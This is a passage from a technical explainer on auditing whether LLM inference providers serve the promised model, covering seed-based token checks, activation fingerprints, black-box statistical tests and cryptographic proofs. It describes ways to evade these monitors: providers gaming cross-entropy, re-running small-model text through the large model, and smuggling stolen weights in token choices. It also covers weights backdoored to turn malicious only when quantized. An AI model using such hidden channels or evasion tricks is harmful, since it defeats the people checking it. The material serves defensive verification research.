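In the three-token example, A has a cross-entropy of 0.55, B 1.05 and C 2.55. The seed should have produced B, so an honest provider returns B and gets a worse score on this token than one that returned A. Over many tokens these chance differences average out, and a provider running the right model should get that model's usual average.

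Cross-entropy needs about 5–10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as quantization, because its scores vary more from token to token. For Llama 3.1 8B, using 4-bit weights raised the average cross-entropy from about 0.51 to 0.56, but the standard deviation across tokens was more than 0.9. The average Token-DiFR score rose by a similar amount, from nearly zero to 0.04, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

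Cross-entropy also depends on the text. A list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random numbers, so two honest answers can have very different averages. To judge a provider fairly, the verifier has to calibrate on similar prompts.

More seriously, a dishonest provider can defeat a check based on average cross-entropy. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that used a degraded version of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its settings until the average cross-entropy looked normal. Detection by cross-entropy fell close to chance for both 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Token-DiFR still detected both, because very few of the many sets of tokens with the same average cross-entropy also fit a given seed.

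In one case, the mixed-hardware test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, cross-entropy detected a temperature of 1.1 that the average Token-DiFR score missed. Average cross-entropy was 0.27 in all the honest runs, whatever the chip or software, and 0.29 at the higher temperature. Honest numerical noise pushes tokens towards likelier and less likely alternatives about equally, whereas a higher temperature consistently favours less likely ones. A verifier with the seed can therefore benefit from calculating both scores. A verifier without it can still use cross-entropy to catch accidental faults and careless cheating, but should not rely on it against a provider that is trying to evade it.

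### What a flag proves

The verifier may misinterpret even a correct flag. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026), another ICML paper, tested Token-DiFR against an attack that Egashira and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker publishes weights that behave normally at full precision but become malicious when quantized. A user can therefore test the full-precision version, find nothing wrong, and deploy a 4-bit version that, for example, writes insecure code.

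The study used three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour: refusing harmless requests, inserting chosen content and writing vulnerable code. The verifier could query the served model and had a trusted full-precision copy for reference. Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments as well as malicious ones, so the user could not tell from its results which weights were dangerous.

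To fix this, the researchers measured how far an honest 4-bit version differs from the full-precision reference, then tested whether the suspect version differed in a way that the lower precision could not explain. With this precision-matched calibration, the test flagged every malicious version they tried and none of the clean ones. These results may not hold in practice, because the models were far smaller than those that commercial hosts usually serve, and an attacker who knew about the test might design weights to pass it.

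Whether a flag on an honest 4-bit deployment is a mistake depends on the specification. If the provider promised the law firm 16-bit weights, the flag is correct and the firm can rightly complain. If the specification allows 4-bit weights, the flag is a mistake, because the verifier calibrated the test on the wrong runs. Either way, the flag shows only that the provider's tokens differ from the reference by more than the calibration runs did. The cause could be quantization, tampering, a different chip, an outdated system prompt or a bug.

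The verifier can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by rescoring the same tokens against other specifications. If they fit a 4-bit version much better than the 16-bit one, quantization is the likely explanation. If no specification fits, the verifier has to ask the provider for more information. A single flagged batch may also be a false alarm due to chance. Repeated flags on fresh samples soon rule out chance, but not bad calibration, which would cause the same false alarm every time.

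### Limiting hidden messages

Rinberg and colleagues use the same comparison to limit how much data an attacker can smuggle out in a model's answers. They calculate the most data any encoding could carry without triggering the check, so they don't have to guess which one the attacker will use.

For each candidate token, the verifier estimates the probability that benign noise would have made that token win with the logged seed. It accepts only tokens with a probability above a threshold. In the three-token example, suppose the noise in the gap between two tokens has a standard deviation of 0.2. A then wins about 7% of the time, and C practically never wins. With a threshold of 1%, the verifier accepts A and B.

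An attacker can exploit that choice by sending A for a 0 and B for a 1, which carries one bit. If the verifier accepts only one token, the attacker can send nothing at that position. In general, if $|A_t|$ is the number of acceptable tokens at position $t$, a whole answer can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

With no check at all, the attacker could use the whole vocabulary, which gives about 16 bits per token.

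The estimated probabilities aren't perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. To avoid raising the alarm over all of these, Rinberg and colleagues also look at how the token ranks by its raw logit. They divide tokens into three classes, shown here for a rank limit of 8:

| Class | Probability under benign noise | Rank by logit | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
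| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | $\log_2 \lvert A_t \rvert$ bits |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Below the top 8 | About 16 bits |

The tests covered four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token. If a terabyte of answers left the data centre each day, stealing a one-terabyte model undetected would take more than 200 days instead of one.

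The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The lower figure is almost certainly right, and the abstract seems to be missing a percent sign, because the appendix plots the same trade-off on an axis marked in percent.

The 0.01% covers only honest tokens that the check labels dangerous. It may label up to another 0.5% suspicious. Both rates are per token, so false alarms add up over an answer. If errors are independent, about one honest 500-token answer in 20 contains a token labelled dangerous. An answer of that length also contains up to 2.5 tokens labelled suspicious on average. A laboratory could not investigate each of these, so it would have to look for users or machines with unusually high counts.

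The factor of 200 is also relative to having no defence. An attacker who uses the full 16 bits per token produces gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text would catch. Plausible text leaves less room for hidden data. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the average cross-entropy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.27 nats per token, or about 0.4 bits. At that level, a limit of 0.08 bits per token would make an attacker who keeps the text plausible about five times slower. The seed check helps more when a prompt, such as a request for random numbers, has many plausible answers, because the seed still allows only one or two tokens at each position.

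On the other hand, the calculation favors the attacker by assuming that the outside accomplice knows the seed and exactly which tokens the verifier would accept. Rinberg and colleagues also derive a tighter limit for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. In a model they describe as very simplified, where 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, an answer can carry only about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in 500 tokens. This limit holds only if the seed is longer than the answer, the random draws depend on the tokens already chosen, and the attacker has too little time to search for convenient answers.

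The main uncertainty is whether results from ordinary chats apply to an attack. An attacker can choose the prompts, and some prompts may produce many more near-ties than a typical conversation. Rinberg and colleagues leave this open, though they found that longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the protection slightly.

Noise on commercial servers could also let an attacker get more data past the check than these experiments suggest. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged, about 5% of the points on the map had more than one continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%. They attribute the difference to the load on OpenAI's servers and the way the company spreads inference across machines. A laboratory would have to measure the noise on its own servers before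 it could estimate how much data might get through.

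## Comparing internal activations and probabilities

Token-DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens because most tokens match even when the wrong model generated them. Suppose 4-bit weights lower the logit of "Paris" in the "capital of France" example from 5.0 to 4.7. At T = 1 its probability falls from 83.1% to 78.5%, so with a shared seed the two versions pick different tokens in fewer than 5% of draws. In the other draws, the matching tokens give the verifier no sign that the weights changed.

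The change does leave a trace inside the model at every position. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations, and the model turns the last layer's list into logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers for each token. Quantized weights shift many of them slightly, whichever token comes out. (The probes that some compliance checks use read the same kind of values.)

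The verifier can get its own activations from the prefill pass it already runs, but it also needs the provider's, which take up a lot of space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing the last layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 terabytes. An ordinary hash would be tiny, but benign noise alters a few digits of the activations, which changes the whole hash. The provider instead saves a fingerprint, a short record that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

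### TOPLOC: the largest activations

TOPLOC comes mainly from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on GPUs belonging to strangers. It works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 last-layer activations furthest from zero.
2. It encodes their positions and values in a 258-byte fingerprint.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through the model in prefill and finds its own 128 largest activations.
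4. It reads the provider's values at those positions from the fingerprint and compares them with its own.

Large activations are the most reliable to compare, because rounding affects small values more. Ong and colleagues compared the activations from generation and prefill at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The exponents, which give the rough size of floating-point numbers, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

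Storing each position and value separately would take 6 bytes per activation. TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through all the points. With only two points, this is a straight line. If position 3 has the value 10 and position 7 has the value 18, the line is $y = 2x + 4$, and the provider stores the 2 and the 4 instead of all four numbers. A verifier that also finds its largest activations at positions 3 and 7 puts those positions into the formula and gets 10 and 18 back. If it finds one at position 5 instead, it gets 14, which is unrelated to the provider's activation there. The real fingerprint has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding. It averages about 8 bytes per token.

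For models running in the usual 16-bit format, the verifier rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects one if the mantissas, where the exponents match, differ by an average of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8, on a scale with 128 steps.

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the promised model, on various chips and software | At most 28 |
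| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

These tests produced no false alarms and no misses. Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so the perfect score is weaker evidence, although the gap between 28 and 67 leaves plenty of room for a threshold.

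The test's success at detecting lower precision should be interpreted more cautiously, because it detected 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit ones, whereas a host that wants to save money is more likely to go from 16 bits to 8 or 4. In preliminary experiments with 8-bit inference, the margin was small, and Ong and colleagues think the test might be reliable only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software. They did not test compressed caches, and they expect small changes to a prompt or light fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

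They also warn that a customer could search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, to make an honest provider fail verification. This matters if providers pay a penalty for each failure.

### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

The second scheme, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the whole list of activations instead of picking out the largest. The provider and verifier agree on a seed, unrelated to the sampling seed, and use it to generate the same random matrix $P$. The matrix turns a list $a$ of $D$ activations into a much shorter list of $k$ numbers:

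$$f = Pa$$

The provider sends $f$. The verifier gets its own activations $\hat{a}$ from prefill, computes $\hat{f} = P\hat{a}$ and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

$$d = \lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert_2$$

As with Token-DiFR, it averages the distances over several tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

In an invented example with four activations and a one-number fingerprint, the matrix is the single row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The fingerprint is half the first activation, minus half the second, plus half the third, plus half the fourth.

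| Run | Activations | Fingerprint | Distance from verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 4.1, 0.9, −2.0, 3.1 | 2.15 | |
| Honest provider | 4.0, 1.0, −2.0, 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| Provider with 4-bit weights | 3.4, 1.5, −1.6, 2.2 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

Every activation contributes to the fingerprint, so a change to any of them can alter it. Differences can cancel out by chance, so a real fingerprint uses more than one number. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that, with enough numbers, a random projection approximately preserves relative distances, so two lists of activations that are far apart will have fingerprints that are far apart.

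Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on the same models and faults as Token-DiFR. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the stricter AUC again counts only false positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: stricter AUC | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: stricter AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
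| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The paper's headline claim, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights from two tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. By the stricter measure, detection takes four tokens. For the 8-bit cache, eight tokens of activations did about as well as 3,000 tokens scored with Token-DiFR.

The verifier can therefore judge each answer separately, which makes mixed routing easier to catch. It can detect even a one-sentence answer from a 4-bit copy of the model.

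The method could not detect sampling faults, as its design implies. The stricter AUC stayed at about 0.51 for a wrong seed and for a temperature of 1.1, regardless of how many tokens the verifier used. The ordinary AUC was around 0.85 for both, probably because the classifier detected differences between chips in the honest pool.

### How many bytes a fingerprint needs

A verifier can shorten a fingerprint by keeping fewer numbers per token or by skipping tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tried many combinations for Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC, and looked for the smallest fingerprint that would expose an 8-bit cache within 32 tokens. The verifier always used an H200 chip. The table gives bytes per token:

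| Stricter AUC required | Scheme | Llama 3.1 8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Activation-DiFR | 0.125 | 0.156 | 1.438 |
| 0.95 | TOPLOC | 0.219 | 0.312 | 7.25 |
| 0.999 | Activation-DiFR | 0.312 | 0.281 | 7.25 |
| 0.999 | TOPLOC | 0.625 | 0.562 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | Activation-DiFR | 0.375 | 0.375 | 30 |
| 0.9999 | TOPLOC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54 |

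Karvonen and colleagues summarise the saving as 25–75%, though it is sometimes larger in the mixed-hardware column, where 7.25 bytes is 77% less than 32. TOPLOC is the only earlier scheme in the comparison. The calculation uses one byte for each number in a fingerprint, while TOPLOC as published uses two, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute sizes.

Mixed hardware affects the number of bytes needed more than the choice of scheme does. At a required AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needs about 26 times as many bytes when the provider uses an A100 as when both sides use an H200. The cause is the same benign noise that kept Token-DiFR from detecting small faults on this model.

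The results also help explain why TOPLOC has trouble detecting quantization. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single set of thresholds for all models. When they calibrated TOPLOC on honest runs of each model, it detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens, so its fingerprints do contain enough information to detect 4-bit quantization.

Even 32 bytes per token is small compared with the roughly 200 bytes it takes to stream one token to a user. For a large provider, storage matters more than bandwidth. At 8 bytes per token, a service that generates 17 billion 500-token answers a day would accumulate 68 terabytes of fingerprints daily. A provider that has committed to the fingerprints can store them itself until the verifier asks for some.

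### LOGIC: probabilities at a few positions

Both schemes described so far need activations, which serving software does not normally return. Most serving software can return the probabilities of the top tokens, which LOGIC uses instead. Singh (2025) describes the method in *LOGIC*, a blog post for Inference.net, which sells inference on a network of other people's GPUs and uses LOGIC to check them. The evidence therefore comes from a company with an interest in the result. Singh included code with the post and promised a paper later.

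The procedure has four steps:

1. For each token of the answer, the GPU's operator sends the logarithms of the 20 highest token probabilities. Rounded to three decimal places and compressed, they take about 25–31 bytes.
2. The verifier picks ten positions in the answer at random and recomputes the probabilities there.
3. At each position, it keeps only the tokens that appear in both lists.
4. It pools the operator's values from all ten positions, does the same with its own, and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

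The test measures the largest gap between the two pools' cumulative distributions. If 40% of the operator's values and 55% of the verifier's lie below −3, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, and LOGIC accepts the operator if the p-value is at least 0.95.

If the two pools were independent samples from the same distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and about 95% of honest operators would fail at that threshold. Honest operators pass because their pool is almost a copy of the verifier's, which pushes the p-value close to 1. The p-value therefore doesn't give a false positive rate, and the verifier has to calibrate the threshold on honest runs. Pooling also discards which probability belongs to which token. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching pairs, which restores some of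 that information.

Inference.net tested LOGIC on Llama 3.2 3B with 10,000 prompts. The test used ten probabilities at each of 40 positions, instead of the default 20 probabilities at each of ten positions. Honest operators on an H100 and on an RTX 4090, a gaming chip, scored above 0.999. A 1-billion-parameter substitute scored about 0.006, and an 8-bit version of the right model scored about 0.150. Singh reports perfect separation, but the test covered only one small model and two ways of cheating.

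Singh also describes the verifier's work as ten single-token passes, which take 0.98 seconds in total and are "negligible" compared with full generation. But a verifier starting from the record must first run a prefill pass over the text, which would already give it the probabilities at every position, so the method probably saves little over an ordinary recheck. Running the public *LOGIC* code also requires GPUs that can run vLLM.

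### Proof that a model processed a text

A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. The law firm's host could generate the summary with Llama 8B, run the finished text through Llama 70B in one prefill pass and send the fingerprints from that pass. The verifier would get nearly the same activations and accept the summary.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues say that fingerprints in general prove "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". The text could come from anywhere, including a human. Rinberg and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, apply this point to both TOPLOC and LOGIC.

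Karvonen and colleagues reply that the host still has to run the large model, so it uses the same computing power and memory it was trying to save. They are right about memory, since the large model has to stay loaded, but only partly right about computing power, because prefill takes less of it than decoding.

The table gives rough estimates of processing time as a percentage of an honest run, assuming that the prompt and answer are equally long and that prefill takes a quarter as long per token as decoding. It also assumes that 4-bit weights speed up only decoding, by a factor of four at most, and that reading the cache takes up a quarter of decoding time.

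| What the host does | Cost if nobody checks | Cost with valid fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 8B model write for a 70B model | 11% | 51% |
| Generates with 4-bit weights | At least 40% | At least 60% |
| Generates with an 8-bit cache | 90% | 110% |

In this example, fingerprints would remove any net gain from compressing the cache, but a host that swaps models would still save about half its computation. It would save more on a short question with a long answer.

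The reply also requires the host to send the fingerprint with every answer, or at least commit to it, before the verifier picks which answers to check. Otherwise, the host could run the large model on only those few answers.

Cost does not deter a provider whose motive is something other than saving money. An intruder who hides stolen weights in a model's answers can run the altered text through the genuine model and record valid fingerprints. Unintentional sampling bugs would also go undetected. In Anthropic's bug, the top token was dropped after the model had computed its logits, so the activations would have matched perfectly.

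### Whether a host can fake the values without the large model

The argument about compute assumes that the host can't produce the right values with less of it. Ong and colleagues consider training a smaller model to imitate the large model's last layer. They think this is unlikely to work because a smaller model that reliably imitated that layer would perform as well as the original, though an under-trained large model might be easier to imitate.

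*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on forging activations, though under a different scheme. The server commits to all its activations, and the verifier checks a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations that would pass by searching for suitable values step by step, by working backwards from the desired output, and by swapping logits. None of these attacks worked on an image classifier or on Llama 2 7B. This makes forgery look difficult, but TOPLOC checks only the last layer, where a forger has fewer values to get right. The paper's formal guarantee also covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the claimed model's.

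### LOGIC's claim to catch substitution during decoding

TOPLOC validates both the prompt and the answer. For a 512-token answer, it records one fingerprint for the prompt and 16 during decoding, and the verifier recomputes them in a prefill pass over both the prompt and the answer. Singh mistakenly describes TOPLOC as validating only the prompt, and concludes that it, unlike LOGIC, does not detect a cheaper model used for decoding.

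LOGIC catches an operator that decodes with a small model and sends that model's probabilities, just as TOPLOC would catch one that sends the small model's activations. But an operator can decode with the small model, then run the claimed model over the finished text and send the claimed model's probabilities. These agree with the verifier's at every position, so sampling positions from the answer doesn't help, and LOGIC is no better than TOPLOC against this attack.

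To catch the careful operator, the verifier has to check whether the tokens fit the large model's probabilities. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Prime Intellect used TOPLOC and added such a check. The verifier looks at the probability the large model gave each chosen token. In honest answers, most of these probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens the large model would hardly ever have picked. A separate rule requires the large model to have given the end-of-answer token a probability above 0.1, so that operators can't save money by stopping early.

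This check doesn't use the seed, so it shares some of the weakness of cross-entropy. An operator could replace only the tokens that the large model finds very unlikely and keep the rest of the small model's text. Token-DiFR makes this much harder because each token must also fit the logged random draw. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR together for critical applications, and the verifier can get the values needed for both from one prefill pass.

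Wang and colleagues object that TOPLOC needs a trusted party to rerun the computation. So does every method in the table below, although a customer using an open-weight model can do the rerun itself. Fingerprints also need more cooperation from the host, because the code that saves them must run on its servers. Saving them takes little computing (Jaghouar and colleagues measured a loss of about 1% in tokens per second). An ordinary customer can't add the code to a host's servers, but a laboratory can add it to its own servers, and an inspector could require it.

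| Method | Sampling seed needed? | Changes to serving software | Tokens needed | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Yes, except at temperature zero | None, if the provider logs or accepts seeds | About 300–1,000 for 4-bit weights; 1,000–5,000 or more for an 8-bit cache | The specified model and sampling settings would have produced these tokens |
| TOPLOC | No | Code to save activations | 32 for a different model or an altered prompt | The specified model processed this text |
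| Activation-DiFR | No | Code to save and project activations | 2–4 for 4-bit weights; about 16 for an 8-bit cache, more on mixed hardware | The specified model processed this text |
| LOGIC | No | None, if the software returns top probabilities | 40 positions in the test with 8-bit weights | The specified model processed this text |

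## When the verifier cannot run the model

All the methods so far need someone to run the model. A customer of a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't, because the developer keeps the weights secret. Even with a full log of seeds, the customer can't run a prefill pass, and so has no logits to score the tokens against and no activations to compare with a fingerprint. The customer also can't see hidden instructions or reasoning, or tell whether the provider cut the context short or reused a cached answer to a similar request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these last two as further ways for a provider to save money.

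A customer who cannot run the model can still collect many answers and look for statistical differences. The provider can also supply evidence about its computation without sharing the weights.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the service and a trusted reference, then tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source.

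The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, called a kernel. The one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). Leaving out a scaling factor, the test statistic is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

where $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, $\bar{k}_{SS}$ is the average between two of the service's answers, and $\bar{k}_{RS}$ is the average between one of each. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose reference answers agree with each other at 10 positions on average, the service's answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 9. The statistic is 10 + 14 − 18 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

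To find out whether 6 is unusually high, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the service fails the test, which has a 5% false positive rate.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes that included 4-bit and 8-bit weights and watermarked text. Power is the chance of flagging a service that really differs. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between model families. It detected the swap that worries the law firm, Llama 3.1 8B in place of the 70B version, only 75% of the time.

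Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference samples varied. This suggests that Perplexity's service produced less varied output, but the test can't show whether the cause was quantization, a sampling setting or a bug. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together and say that the company did not see the results before publication.

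### Asking each question only once

A host that receives the same 25 prompts ten times each may recognise an audit and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid repeated prompts. Their procedure is:

1. Send 100 different, ordinary prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted local copy of the model.
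3. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of candidates its tokens rank, averaging the logarithms of the ranks.
4. Find where the service's answer falls among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.
5. Test whether those 100 positions are spread evenly.

If the service's answer scores higher than 30% of the local answers, its position is 0.30. When the service runs the same model, every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A degraded model that often picks low-ranked tokens produces too many positions near 1.

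Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a dishonest host diverted from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05 on this measure, since it would still raise false alarms 5% of the time. Both tests in the table used 100 requests to the service:

| What the host substituted | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
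| 8-bit weights | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| A hidden prompt that removes the model's safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test detects 8-bit weights well. The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a host that knows how the test works. Such a host could use its substitute only for requests where the substitute is likely to score normally.

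These tests can also flag differences that don't come from cheating. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, while the rank-based test flagged it only 19% of the time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

*API-TAIL* handles this problem by estimating the temperature that best explains the host's answers, then counting the answers that still look atypical. It calibrates that count on many legitimate set-ups. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints tested and detected a host that diverted 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests. The fees came to cents, and local scoring took a few GPU-minutes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proposes a small pilot to estimate how many requests an audit will need, so the auditor can drop it early if it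 is hopeless.

All these tests assess a service from many answers, because either model could have written any single one. In the earlier example, 4-bit weights lowered the probability of "Paris" from 83.1% to 78.5%, so seeing "Paris" once raises the odds that the genuine model wrote it by only about 6%. The law firm could learn that its host probably serves another model some of the time, but it couldn't show that a particular summary came from that model.

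### Closed models and resellers

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both need a local copy of the model, which limits them to open-weight models. The MMD test needs only text from a reference, which can be the developer's own service.

*KBF* (2026) uses the developer's service to check resellers of closed models. Its questions cover facts at the edge of the genuine model's knowledge. Most models answer correctly about common facts, and even the genuine model answers inconsistently about very obscure ones, so the facts in between are the most useful for telling models apart. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and rejected none of the 16 genuine services. With only 16 genuine cases, though, the false positive rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). For services that run AI agents, *AgentProv*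 (2026) applies the MMD test to an agent's tool choices instead of its words.

These methods do not check the developer, because if the developer quietly moves its own service to a cheaper model, the reference changes too. A customer who saved earlier answers can use the MMD test to detect a change, but the test cannot show whether the new model is the one the developer claims to run.

### Proving the computation

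With a cryptographic proof, the provider does the extra work. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, usually built from hashes. After answering a request, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without having the weights or rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights except that they produce this answer from this prompt.

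Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the matrix multiplication the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes about 50 million, and a wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail. Proof systems use similar random checks, but on values the provider has committed to, so the verifier never needs the matrices.

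A proof only links an answer to a commitment, so the commitment must be linked separately to a model's name and reputation. An outside evaluator could do this by demanding proofs during its own tests. Customers would then know they were getting the model the evaluator had tested.

Early proof systems were too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, which took 986 seconds to produce the commitment and 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems can prove a finished text as a whole, much as prefill processes it in one pass.

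*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for complete answers from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and from Google's Gemma 3. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 when many machines share the work. At 86 tokens a minute, a 500-token summary would take nearly six minutes to prove. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The paper reports no significant loss in accuracy, which suggests that the proved computation differs from the original model's.

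Three systems from 2026 show how far the field has come since zkLLM, whose row gives a measurement by Anchuri and colleagues:

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Does it cover production arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per forward pass | 0.18 MB | No, a whole-number approximation |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, in large batches | 19 MB per 1,024 tokens | No, whole numbers and no random sampling |
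| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No, whole numbers |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per proof | 8 MB | Yes, within rounding tolerances |

Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a customer can check a proof in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's own comparison, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model; FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

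The proof system is still a research prototype. It handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens of context, so the law firm's 1,500-token contract wouldn't fit. The researchers formally proved that the protocol is secure, but they didn't prove that the fast software matches it. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

### The arithmetic problem

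Most proof systems need exact integer arithmetic, so a provider that uses floating-point numbers has to convert its model and serve the converted version. If it serves the ordinary model and tries to prove the answer afterwards, the tokens won't match. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. FlashProve's looser settings accept some mismatches, but the resulting proofs give less assurance.

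*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured how converting a model to whole numbers affects its quality. The converted version of Qwen2.5 32B picked the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general-knowledge and maths benchmarks. A customer might accept that loss, but would be buying a slightly different model.

Sable's proof covers every token, the random sampling and the decision to stop, whereas Solberg says that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default and accepts an answer that the provider cut short. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Publishing about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models whose customers have no GPU.

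FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher, lets the production server run in its usual floating-point format. The server records its intermediate results, and the provider commits to them. The proof covers a random sample of the steps, each of which may differ from the exact result by a permitted rounding error. These errors can't build up, because every check starts from the server's own recorded inputs.

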